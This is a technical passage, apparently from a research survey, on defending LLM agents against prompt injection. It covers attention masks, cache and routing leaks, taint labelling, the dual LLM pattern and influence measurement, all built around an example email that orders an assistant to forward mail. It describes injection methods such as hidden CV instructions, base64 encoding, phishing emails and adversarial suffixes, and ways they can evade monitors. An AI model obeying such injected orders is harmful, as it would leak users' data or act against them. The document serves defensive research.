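*MEMENTO* (2026), which describes a method for saving memory rather than a defence, gives some idea of how much information survives in this way. The model reasons in blocks, writes a short summary of each block, and then can no longer read that block. But it computed the summary's keys and values while the block was still visible.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a small classifier to recover the digits from cached keys and values. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. The classifier recovered 65% of the digits for Qwen3-8B and 71% for Qwen3-32B from the cache of that block's summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. It still recovered 26.7% and 23.0% from the next block's summary, which the model wrote after losing access to the passcode. It did no better than chance on a summary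 written before the passcode appeared. In both models, the digits were much easier to recover from the last layer of the next block's summary than from the fourth, as one would expect if the information needs several layers to pass from position to position.

A second experiment kept the text of the summaries unchanged but recomputed their keys and values without access to the blocks. Accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of this drop may have occurred because the researchers had trained the model only with the original kind of cache, a problem that doesn't affect the passcode experiment.

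Erasing the span's own entries comes too late, as it does for W once the model has processed U2. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes overwriting entries with zeros, but even this leaves every stored entry outside the erased stretch unchanged.

Russinovich proposes that the server either compute each cache under the same visibility rule as the request that will use it, or keep a separate cache for each group of users with the same permissions. Both options reduce the saving from sharing a cache. The server can still share the part of the cache before the first restricted span, because the causal mask prevents those entries from depending on the span, but it has to process the rest once per group.

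### Layers that a mask doesn't reach

The running state in a recurrent layer bypasses the attention mask, and the layer has no scores to which the software could add minus infinity. A toy version with single numbers is

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

Suppose S, W and U2 are one token each and contribute 2, $w$ and 1. The state is 2 after S, $1 + w$ after W and $1.5 + 0.5w$ after U2. The last state still depends on $w$, so the outsider's email reaches U2 even if every attention layer has a perfect mask.

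Russinovich's remedy is to evaluate the recurrence twice. The second pass computes the state for positions outside the span as if the span's inputs were absent. In the toy version, if the second pass skips W, the state at U2 is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$ for any value of $w$. Five of his ten models needed this second pass. In Qwen3.5-4B, recurrent layers outnumber attention layers three to one, so masking only attention would leave most layers unmasked.

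Software written for other purposes can also leave layers open. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a system in which a model chooses which parts of a long input to attend to, and the serving software skips the rest. The mask covers only the layers that can attend to the whole input. It leaves out recurrent layers and sliding-window layers, in which each position reads only a limited number of recent tokens, because these already take little compute. That is sensible for saving time, but the same mask would fail as a security measure in the mailbox example, because U2 comes directly after W and could still read it through a sliding-window layer.

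The same system stores keys and values in blocks of tokens. It extends each part it keeps to the nearest block boundary so that it never drops a token the model selected. This can add up to one extra block at each edge, or a few dozen tokens in total. To enforce a veto, the software would have to round inward instead, or mask individual tokens at the edges, because an instruction to forward mail can fit in a few dozen tokens.

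Adding such a mask to a production server takes some work. *MEMENTO* reports that none of the main serving frameworks had a built-in way to give each request its own mask and change it as the model writes, so *MEMENTO* had to modify one of them, vLLM. An ordinary veto is easier, since the marked spans in a prompt are known before the model starts to reply. But an assistant that fetches more mail as it works would need to extend the mask during the conversation.

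### Rounding and other people's requests

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ first loses the 0.1 to rounding, so the total is 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

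A server processes requests from many users in batches. Kernels, the programs that run each operation on the graphics processor, add numbers in an order suited to the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one, even though repeating an identical batch gives identical results. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this. *CoRun* (2026) defines them as kernels that give a request the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where the request sits in it.

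This problem is less serious than a stale cache. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, the differences come from the batch size, and no information leaks between requests in the same batch. The number of other users online also doesn't depend on what the outsider wrote in W. So in a model without expert layers, a server that meets only the first condition still keeps W's content away from U2, but its operator can no longer confirm this by comparing bits.

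An operator also can't confirm a leak by swapping the hidden text and comparing replies, because a different batch can change the reply too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the rest tended to diverge almost immediately.

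Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use optimisations that depend on batch size. Gond and colleagues found that turning on the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving framework, cut throughput by 24% to 36%. In a separate test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed deterministic output, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

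Their own system generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recomputes them in groups of fixed size. It discards any token that doesn't match and replaces the cached keys and values with the recomputed ones. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same test. *CoRun* instead uses padding so that the kernels always run with the same batch size. Neither method blocks any route from the span, so both would have to be used in addition to the veto.

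Operators can switch on batch invariance in vLLM, although vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. Of Russinovich's ten models, only gpt-oss-120B is on the developers' list of validated models. Others may work, but an operator would have to test them.

### Experts with limited room

Many large models replace the feed-forward network in some or all layers with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This design can break either of the two conditions, depending on how the router works.

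In the simplest design, the router chooses experts for each token using only that token's state, so routing passes no information between positions. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may accept. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes a rule that discards later tokens once earlier ones have filled an expert. Suppose an expert has room for 20 tokens, S and U use 8 places, and the outsider writes W so that its tokens take the other 12. The expert then does not process a later token in U2 that needs it, so W's content changes that token's state even though U2 never attends to W.

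The route can even connect separate users. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy setting that a malicious request could change a model's output on someone else's request in the same batch, because both requests competed for the same limited places. A mask inside one user's request does not prevent this.

Other routers let each expert pick the tokens it fits best. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that this design lets later tokens in a sequence influence the routing of earlier ones. W could then change the states at S and U, which even an unmodified causal mask would normally protect. The study uses routers that choose experts for each token and never discard tokens, which prevents both forms of influence.

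Even this safer design can break bitwise equality. *RaMP* (2026) explains that the number of tokens sent to an expert sets the size of the matrix its kernel multiplies, and that the fastest way to divide the work depends on this size. If changing the text in W sends more tokens to an expert that U2 also uses, the kernel may divide the work differently and therefore round U2's numbers differently. Unlike the effect of server load, this difference depends on W's content. It is tiny and would change the reply only when two candidate tokens were almost equally likely, but it violates the proposition.

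This may be why gpt-oss-120B passed the substitution test only when Russinovich had the software compute every expert for every token. Doing so stops the size of each multiplication from depending on the text, but it also removes much of the reason for having experts, which is to avoid running the whole network on each token.

### What the length gives away

The proposition covers only spans of equal length because the veto does not hide a span's length, which depends on its content. The model encodes positions, so the states at later tokens depend on how many tokens came before them. If a marked span contains either "none" or a list of a patient's illnesses, those later states can reveal which. The span's existence and location are visible in the same way.

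In the mailbox example, this gives the outsider a little control, because the length of their email shifts the positions of U2 and G. They can't use this to convey an order to forward mail, but a very long email would put the owner's follow-up far from the developer's instructions.

Russinovich proposes padding spans to fixed lengths. If every span takes up 512 tokens, its length no longer carries information. If there are several sizes, such as 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, the choice of size still leaks a little information about the text's length to later positions. Larger padding hides more but uses more computation.

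The software must also ensure that no token crosses the boundaries of the hidden span. Tokenisers merge common sequences of characters, and a merge across a boundary could put some of the span's first letters in a token outside it. Changing the hidden text could then change the tokens outside the span before the model computes anything. Russinovich's software checks that no token crosses a boundary and keeps the markers outside the span. The operator must prevent an outsider from closing the span early by writing the end marker inside it.

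### Why not just delete the text?

Deletion needs no special kernels, second evaluation or padding. Russinovich accepts that if one trusted component handles all incoming text and can delete the unwanted part, then deletion is simpler and already ensures that the model doesn't use it. He gives several reasons for keeping the text and masking it:

- People may need the original document intact, with the hidden passage still visible to them.
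- Different requests may have different permissions for the same document.
- Documents are often split into pieces, stored and retrieved again. If the markers travel with the text, the serving software can still enforce the rule at the last step before the model.
- Masking leaves every other token in the same place, so references to positions in the document still work. It also makes the bit-for-bit comparison possible.

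The case for masking is strongest when permissions vary between requests, as with the contract that lawyers and sales staff share. An operator also gains the most from a shared cache in these cases, so that is where the guarantee is easiest to break by accident.

Russinovich proposes several uses. A law firm could keep clients' matters separate within one assistant. A company could leave secrets in a document for its staff while hiding them from the model. An organisation that screens applicants could hide a protected attribute, such as sex, although other details might still reveal it. An operator could run a request with and without a passage to measure exactly what difference it made. To prevent prompt injection, the software would mark every fetched email or web page on arrival so that nothing in it could affect the reply.

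He presents these as design arguments based on a mechanism he tested, and states that he did not evaluate the deployments themselves. The ten models passed tests of whether hidden text stays hidden. He leaves the question of how well an assistant does its job with such a veto to future work.

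## Why the output has to read the untrusted text

A hard mask either keeps the outsider's whole email out of the reply, including the delivery date, or lets in both the date and the instruction. Russinovich accepts losing the whole email. He recommends the veto only when the goal is to keep the model from using the content, and points to other designs for tasks that need it.

### What the order of the text already protects

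The causal mask already keeps information in the email from reaching S and U, because they come before it. Zhang and colleagues rely on this in their design. They add no penalty when the system prompt's tokens attend to external text, and suppress such attention only for the user's and assistant's tokens.

A typed mask can therefore add protection only for trusted text, such as U2, that comes after untrusted text, and for the tokens the model generates.

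Protecting U2 helps somewhat, because G then works from a clean version of the owner's question. But if G can also read W, the outsider can still directly influence the reply, which the owner reads and which may contain tool calls.

A developer can also protect U2 without a typed mask, by rebuilding the input before each reply in the order S, U, U2, W, G. The causal mask then keeps information from W out of U2. W can read U2, but the integrity rule allows that. The server has to recompute the stored keys and values for W, because it first computed them when U2 did not come before W. This extra computation hardly matters for one email, but it might for a hundred thousand tokens of fetched documents, and a typed mask avoids it. The developer must also move any earlier reply that has read W to a position after U2, so the model no longer sees the conversation in its original order.

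### The date and the order arrive together

Reordering doesn't help with G. Two versions of W could have the same number of tokens but give different delivery dates, 12 May and 19 May. Non-interference requires the same reply to both, but answering the owner's question correctly requires different replies. No system can do both, whatever its architecture, and neither could a human secretary.

The mask can't let G read the sentence with the date but not the sentence with the order unless the two have different labels. Both sentences came from the same sender in the same email, so something would have to find the order before they could be labeled differently.

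Zhang and colleagues do this by hand in their training data. They insert an instruction into a document and label only that instruction as untrusted, while the rest of the document gets the same label as the user's messages. In the mailbox, this would mean trusting the sentence about 12 May as much as the owner's own words while marking the order to forward mail as untrusted. Software that could reliably label only the order as untrusted could delete it instead. A low attack success rate on such data shows that the model ignores text already labelled as an attack, which is much easier than using an email while resisting an order hidden in it. For real deployments, their general policy is to label all external text as untrusted by default, but they acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate retrieved content just as strongly.

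According to Gupta, CIV has a related limitation, because applications that deliberately combine system and user text would need a different architecture. Shilov and colleagues give up the hard guarantee and instead train some attention heads to stop reading untrusted text while others still read it.

### Semantic-Faithful Control

If the reply has to depend on W, a designer might settle for a weaker property than non-interference, one that permits legitimate influence and forbids the rest. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) define such a property in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* and argue that ordinary transformers can never fully satisfy it.

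In their setup, the input consists of a trusted prefix $s$ followed by untrusted text $u$. The model's output $Y(s\|u)$ is a probability for each possible action. The operator $\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ keeps only the control decisions, such as whether to refuse, authorise a tool, route a request or write to memory. The relation $u \equiv u'$ means that two texts have the same meaning for the task and differ only in how someone has encoded it. Semantic-Faithful Control then requires, for every $s$, $u$ and $u'$,

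$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}\,Y(s\|u) = \Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}\,Y(s\|u').$$

Control decisions may depend on what the untrusted text means, but not on how it is written. Suppose an outsider sends an order to forward mail once in plain English and once in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The assistant must be equally likely to forward the mail both times.

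Semantic-Faithful Control is an odd definition of safety against prompt injection, because an assistant that forwards the mail whenever an email asks it to, in any encoding, satisfies it. An assistant that never forwards anything but refuses to process the base64 version violates it. Non-interference for control decisions implies Semantic-Faithful Control, since decisions that ignore $u$ also ignore its encoding, but the converse is false. A proof that no model can have Semantic-Faithful Control would therefore not show that every model will obey some injected order.

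### The exposed path

The first part of the argument splits one attention step into two sums. For a position $c$ whose state influences a control decision, the output is

$$\sum_j a_{cj}v_j \;=\; \sum_{j\ \text{trusted}} a_{cj}v_j \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{untrusted}} a_{cj}v_j .$$

If a position in G gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to S, U and W, the trusted part (S and U) has a total weight of 0.33 and the untrusted part (W) has 0.67. Pant and colleagues show that whenever the untrusted weight is above zero, untrusted content enters a computation that affects control decisions, a result they call control-path exposure. The softmax gives every unmasked position a positive weight, so this is true of any standard model that reads untrusted text. The content doesn't necessarily change the decision, because later layers may remove its effect.

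In Pant and colleagues' setup, all trusted text comes first, so untrusted text can't influence the trusted sum. In the mailbox, W can still influence that sum through U2, even if the untrusted sum at G is zero.

Pant and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about masks. They exempt three kinds of architecture from their theorem: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, policy engines outside the model, and typed attention or hard segment masks. But in their proof of control-path exposure, they state that a model whose control positions give no attention to untrusted text would be "functionally useless", because its output could not depend on the user's input. A hard mask that blocks untrusted text from control positions produces such a model.

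Both statements can be true, but the paper blurs two distinctions that explain how. The first is between the positions that choose tools and those that write the answer. In a standard model, the same generated positions do both, so if they can't attend to untrusted text, nothing in the model can use it. If separate positions do these jobs, the ones that choose tools can have zero attention to W while the ones that write the answer read it freely. The second distinction concerns whose text is untrusted. In the formal setup, $u$ includes the user's own request, and an assistant that chose its actions without reading that request would be useless. The mailbox assistant can choose its actions based on U and U2 and ignore only W.

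### From "not certified" to "fails"

The second part of the argument is that training covers only finitely many encodings of a text. A text can have infinitely many encodings with the same meaning, since someone can paraphrase it, translate it, swap letters for lookalikes or add meaningless suffixes. As Pant and colleagues' finite-coverage lemma states, correct behaviour on the encodings seen in training can't, by itself, guarantee correct behaviour on all of them.

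The main theorem combines the lemma with control-path exposure and with a bound on how reliably anyone can recover a token's source from its internal representation. The proof uses an encoding $u^*$ that training did not cover and shows that the defence cannot guarantee the right decision on it. It then concludes that the equation fails on $u^*$, and therefore that perfect Semantic-Faithful Control is impossible. This does not follow, because the model could still make the right decision on $u^*$ without a guarantee.

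A simple counterexample satisfies all the theorem's premises. Suppose training has left a model with the same control output for every input, so that it never calls a tool, refuses or writes to memory. The model uses one embedding table for all text, has no typed mask, and gives positive attention weights to W. Yet it satisfies the equation for every possible $u$ and $u'$, and someone could prove this by inspecting the weights, without testing any encodings. So the claim that nothing inside the model can guarantee the property is also too strong. The lemma supports only the claim that tests on a finite list of encodings can't guarantee it.

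A separate proposition in the paper excludes models like this one by assumption. Under its assumptions, if an irrelevant change in the text disturbs the internal state, the control probabilities will change for almost all such disturbances. "Almost all" refers to continuous changes in the model's internal numbers, but an attacker can only choose tokens, and there are finitely many token strings of any given length. A finite set has measure zero, so every string the attacker could send might produce one of the exceptions.

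Real models probably do violate the property, if only because it requires exactly equal probabilities. If the plain email leads to forwarding with probability 0.00010 and the base64 version with probability 0.00011, the model violates it. Even a hard mask doesn't ensure exact equality, because base64 makes a text about a third longer, which shifts the positions of U2 and everything after it and can slightly change their states.

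The empirical evidence is stronger than the proof. Pant and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who found meaningless suffixes that made several safety-trained models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. This shows real and harmful violations in those models. Pant and colleagues' own behavioural test adds little. They tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with a system prompt for a financial service, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The injections did change the length, framing and warnings in the replies, which they count as evidence of an exposed path but not as strict violations. Even if a model had complied, that would not have tested the definition, because a fake message from an administrator adds its own meaning instead of just re-encoding the user's question.

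### Positions that decide and positions that read

The way out is to give the two jobs of G to different tokens. Let G1 decide what the assistant will do, and let G2 write whatever text depends on W. G1 gets level 80 and G2 gets level 20. The integrity rule then allows these reads:

| Query position in | S (100) | U (80) | W (20) | U2 (80) | G1 (80) | G2 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | yes | yes | blocked | yes | – | – |
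| G1 | yes | yes | blocked | yes | yes | – |
| G2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When the owner asks about the windows, G1 might be a plan to answer from the email and call no tools. G2 then reads W and gives the answer, "12 May". The positions in S, U, U2 and G1 read only one another, so the earlier induction applies to them. If two versions of W have the same length and generation uses the same random choices, G1 is the same token for token, so the order to forward mail can't add a tool call to the plan.

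The mask alone can't enforce this arrangement. An injection could still make G2 write something that looks like a tool call, so the software that runs tools must accept calls only from G1 and treat everything in G2 as plain text. The marker that opens G1 must also have level 80.

An operator can get the same effect with two separate runs of the model, one that chooses the actions without receiving W and one that receives W but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) calls this the dual LLM pattern and credits it to Simon Willison. A privileged model plans and calls tools, a quarantined model processes untrusted text, and ordinary software passes results between them. The privileged model refers to each result only by a variable name. For example, it can have the software send a message to an address stored in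 a variable without reading the address.

Like deletion, using two separate runs is simpler than using the mask, and it prevents even W's length from affecting the decision. The mask mainly saves computation in long conversations, where the model would otherwise have to process the same text several times in different arrangements.

Both designs have trouble with later turns. Suppose G2 lists two delivery dates offered by the supplier, and the owner replies, "Take the earlier one." The next deciding tokens are not allowed to read G2, so they have no access to the dates that "the earlier one" refers to. The software could store the dates as variables and let the deciding tokens refer to them by name, but somebody has to build that feature in advance.

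### What the reading side can still do

Positions that make no decisions can still cause harm through the text they write. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They apply this requirement to the agent's output too, because a reply can leak data through an embedded link. If G2 writes a link whose address contains part of another email, and the owner's mail program loads it automatically, the outsider receives the data without any tool call from the model.

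Messages to outsiders raise the same problem more directly. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers an assistant that answers meeting requests using its owner's calendar. Non-interference in the confidentiality sense would forbid this, because what the sender receives depends on private data. Dongol instead proposes relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same controls on its tools, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what some email to the reference agent would also have revealed.

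By this standard, the assistant may send the calendar even to someone who merely orders it to, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it add the code to the reply, the assistant fails the standard, because the reference agent never sends the code. In the dual LLM pattern, Dongol lets the attacker choose any answer that the quarantined model could compute from its input, including any secrets in that input. A designer should therefore give G2 only information that the recipient of its text is allowed to have. For a reply to an outsider, the designer has to apply the confidentiality rule as well as the integrity rule.

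Dongol also analyses a simpler control, which he calls a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. He gives a machine-checked proof that any plan run behind such a fence is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The proof assumes that each injection consists of a single call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets or on the software's responses. If the agent reads the email and then a secret while it still has its tools, an injected call can send the secret out before the tools are withdrawn. Withdrawing them after the email but before the secret still exposes whatever was already in the agent's memory.

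Unlike a fence, the split lets an agent send a reply after reading an email, because the software can distinguish a call that G1 planned from one that G2 wrote. Dongol notes that software that refuses every call would also count as relatively secure, so developers have to check separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

### Which tasks fit

A task fits the split if G1 can determine the actions, or a fixed rule for choosing them, before anything reads W. The table applies this test to requests the mailbox owner might make. The boss and invoice examples come from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

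| Request | What G1 settles without W | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me when the windows will arrive | Show the owner an answer | Give a false date |
| Send today's schedule to my boss | Read the calendar, then mail the boss | Change the text of the message through a calendar entry |
| Send this month's invoices to accounting | Check each file separately and send the ones marked as invoices | Get a file of their own included |
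| Book a fitter if the windows arrive before 15 May | Book if the reading side answers yes | Cause or prevent the booking |
| Do what the email asks | Nothing specific | – |

In the first four rows, the outsider still has roughly the same power as any correspondent. A supplier can lie about a delivery date to a human secretary too, and someone who wants a file to reach accounting can send a real invoice. Restricting the reading side's answer to yes or no, as in the fourth row, limits that power further. But the split doesn't make the answers true, and acting on a false date can harm the owner even without a tool call.

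In the last row, the email determines the actions. G1 could pass the whole choice of actions to G2, but then the outsider controls the tools, which is what the split was meant to prevent. If G1 passes on nothing, the assistant can't do the task.

Many useful tasks have this form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that has to inspect a bug report and fix all relevant issues. The report determines which files need changing, and a stranger may have written it. G1 could set limits, such as allowing edits in only one project and no network access, and let the reading side choose within them. The guarantee would then cover only those limits, so it would not stop an injected instruction to weaken a password check in that project. Agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last one have the same difficulty.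 Dongol leaves them out of his analysis because they have no plan fixed before the untrusted read on which to base a reference agent.

Existing defences against injection also do badly on such tasks. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested six of them on three command-line agents. The agents had to use instructions found in the environment when these were relevant to the user's goal, and ignore irrelevant ones. With each of the six defences, the agents followed irrelevant instructions less often but also completed fewer tasks.

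Sometimes a user unknowingly lets an attacker decide what the agent does. In an example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a user asks the agent to open an email about a frozen account and follow the steps, and mentions that the security code is in a file on the desktop. The email is a phishing attempt, and the file holds the recovery phrase that the phishing site is meant to steal. Every label could be correct and the user has authorised the task, so a rule based on origin treats this email exactly like a genuine one from the company's support desk. In some runs, the model directing the agent replaced the harmful step with a protective one, but to do so it had to judge the email's request.

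According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a finer policy would have to find the new instructions inside the data and then decide which ones the agent should follow. The paper presents separating instructions from data as an open research problem and does not settle whether it is possible.

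## Labels on what the model writes

Splitting G into G1 and G2 works when the designer knows beforehand which tokens need to read W. This is harder to know for most assistants, because they open an email, write a few sentences about it, and then read those sentences along with everything else before deciding what to do next. The software therefore needs a rule for labelling each token as the model writes it.

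The cautious rule is the low-water mark, as in CIV:

$$T_k = \min\{\,T_j : \text{token } j \text{ could have influenced token } k\,\}.$$

Security researchers call a label acquired this way "taint". Under a hard mask, the minimum covers only tokens that the mask lets through, directly or through other tokens, so G1 can keep level 80. With only the causal mask, the minimum covers every earlier token in the input.

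### How one email taints the rest

Suppose the mailbox conversation includes the model's tool calls and goes on a little longer, with no typed mask.

| Text, in order | Writer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| S, the system prompt | developer | 100 |
| U, the request for a summary | owner | 80 |
| Call to the tool that fetches mail | model | 80 |
| W, the email about the windows | outsider | 20 |
| Summary of the mail | model | 20 |
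| U2, the question about the windows | owner | 80 |
| G, "They arrive on 12 May" | model | 20 |
| Request to book a dentist for Friday | owner | 80 |
| Call to the calendar tool | model | 20 |
| Note for later: "Windows come on 12 May" | model | 20 |

The model writes the first tool call after reading only S and U, so the call gets level 80. The first token of G, "They", comes after W and gets level 20. The next token, "arrive", gets level 20 from both W and "They". Even if the software then deleted W, the rest of G would still get level 20 from "They" and "arrive". So within a conversation, the label on the model's own text can fall but never rise.

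The dentist has nothing to do with the windows, but the calendar call still has level 20. If the calendar tool accepts only calls at level 80, the software has to refuse a harmless request from the owner.

When the assistant loads the note into a new conversation a week later, every token it writes from then on gets level 20, although W is no longer in the input. If the memory store doesn't save labels, the outsider's claim comes back as if it were the assistant's own trusted text.

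If the inputs are labeled correctly, the rule guarantees that no token gets a higher level than its sources justify. But it treats every email the model has opened as an influence on everything that follows. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "taint explosion".

### Keeping the email out of the conversation

Costa and colleagues measured how much the spread of labels hurts performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. They track labels in the planner, the ordinary software that controls what is sent to the model and which of its tool calls run. Each model reply gets the combined label of everything in the model's input. Before running a consequential tool call, the planner checks that the call's label is still trusted.

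Confidentiality labels combine as in Denning's scheme. Each label is a set of permitted readers, and the combined label contains only the readers who are in every set.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
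| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks, the ordinary planner completed at most half as many tasks in every domain except travel, where the policies allow many tools to run in a tainted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks.

Costa and colleagues' remedy, FIDES, refines the dual LLM pattern. It hides a tool's result behind a variable name only if the result is less trusted than the conversation so far. It checks each field separately, so the model may still see an email's trusted fields, with a variable name in place of the body. The model can also read a variable's contents, but this lowers the label of the whole conversation.

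To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the model fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the variable that holds the summary. It chooses the tool and the recipient without reading any mail, so both remain trusted and only the message body is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted body. In the mailbox, W would stay in a variable and the dentist call would keep level 80.

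With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner, averaged over the four applications. With o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better, the difference was 16 points. Some of the remaining failures came from poor planning, as in one chat task where the model requested a list of channels it didn't need and the result tainted the conversation. Other failures were unavoidable, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In over 40% of the banking and chat tasks, the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the data contains.

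After Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner without checks, and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. But they had marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. The result therefore shows that the planner enforces its labels, but it is no evidence that anyone could label a real mailbox equally well.

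The enforcement is guaranteed because ordinary software applies it whatever the model writes. For confidential data, the formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy, and it is weaker than non-interference. It stops Denning's explicit flows but not the implicit ones, so someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still learn something about a secret. Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid publicly visible calls once the agent has read a secret.

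### Dropping the labels of text that didn't matter

Another way to save the dentist appointment is to show that W did not influence it. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propagate only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. They tried two versions, one that supplies retrieved text through the prompt and one based on a *k*-nearest-neighbours language model, which looks up similar stored passages when it predicts the next token. In an agent setting, their method did better in over 85% of cases than a baseline that predicts the label through introspection.

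According to Costa and colleagues, the method also generates the response again from the influential messages alone. If W is not among them, the new response doesn't need W's label, because the model generated it without reading W. Removing the label from the original response would instead rely on a guess that W hadn't influenced it. If the method misjudges influence, the main effect is that the new response may be less useful because it lacks something it needed.

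W can still affect which messages the software keeps, since it was among the candidates. For example, an outsider might write W so that another sender's email seems irrelevant. With ten emails there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible selections, so the choice can pass on at most 10 bits. The method changes nothing for the question about the windows, because the correct answer depends on W and has to carry W's label.

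### Measuring influence with derivatives

Štorek and colleagues measure how much a span of the input influences the next token, not just whether it does. For a given input, they add small random amounts to the embeddings in that span and calculate how much the next-token probabilities change. They want to know the mutual information $I(u;Y)$, the number of bits that the next token $Y$ reveals about the random change $u$, which has variance $\tau$ in each coordinate. The mutual information is zero if changing the span does not affect the next-token probabilities.

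Computing this exactly is infeasible for a large model, so they use its derivatives. The model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p$. Let the matrix $A$, a Jacobian, contain the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the span's embeddings. Then

$$M = A^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)A, \qquad \mathrm{GIF} = \tfrac12 \log_2 \det(I + \tau M).$$

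The factor in the middle weights a change in the logits by how much it alters the probabilities. The main theorem, which they checked with the proof-verification program Lean, is

$$I(u;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF} + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0,$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. They call this property local soundness. For small enough changes around one particular input, GIF doesn't undercount the flow by more than a negligible amount.

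Their main example is an applicant's CV containing a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The flow into the agent's recommendation is 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the rest. A single token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can reveal at most about 17 bits, so the 82-bit figure must either be a total over several tokens or overstate the flow, as an upper bound can.

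### What "locally sound" leaves out

An attacker replaces one text with another rather than making small changes to embeddings, and this can greatly change what the model does. Suppose a model represents an email by one number $x$ and forwards the owner's mail with probability $1/(1+e^{-10x})$. If a harmless email has $x=-2$ and an attack has $x=2$, the probability of forwarding is about two in a billion for the harmless email and almost 1 for the attack.

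But the curve is nearly flat at both points. With $\tau = 0.01$, GIF is about 1.5 billionths of a bit for either email. This is consistent with the theorem, which here covers changes in $x$ of around 0.1, while swapping the emails changes $x$ by 4. So a model could obey an injection with complete confidence and show almost no local flow. An attacker who knew about the measurement could try to write such an injection.

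The theorem also applies to only one output token at a time and holds the rest of the text fixed, including what the model has already written. So if W determines the first word of a tool call and that word determines the later words, the measured flow from W to the later words can be close to zero. The theorem also doesn't give a value of $\tau$ below which the leftover error is small.

In practice, the software uses random probes to approximate a simpler bound. On 150 tokens from tool calls, the finest approximation tested had a relative error of 36%, although it ranked the input tokens in nearly the same order as the exact calculation. Štorek and colleagues also ran the analysis on a model with 0.6 billion parameters when a model 200 times larger had acted, and detection scores changed by less than one percentage point. This is useful to an operator who can't inspect the larger model,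 but the theorem then applies only to the smaller model.

So GIF gives estimates, and the experiments mostly test how well it ranks tokens. Štorek and colleagues checked whether the tokens of an injection, or of private data, rank higher in runs where the agent violated the policy than in runs where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over six models, counting the 50 highest-ranked tokens.

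| Benchmark | GIF | Attention-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The gap suggests that attention weights are a poor guide to what influenced an output. This test uses the benchmarks' labels for which tokens are injected or private, which a deployed system wouldn't have. In deployment, the one to three highest-ranked spans go to another language model, which allows or denies each tool call. This judge did 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as the same model reading the whole record. With a single span, it used about a third as many tokens on the two injection benchmarks. But the judge still has to read the attacker's words, which could mislead it.

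The ranking can also reveal an injection's influence that a pass-or-fail test misses. In one AgentDojo run, the agent emailed the attacker's address but with the wrong contents, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the address to the injection.

### Answers too small to hold an order

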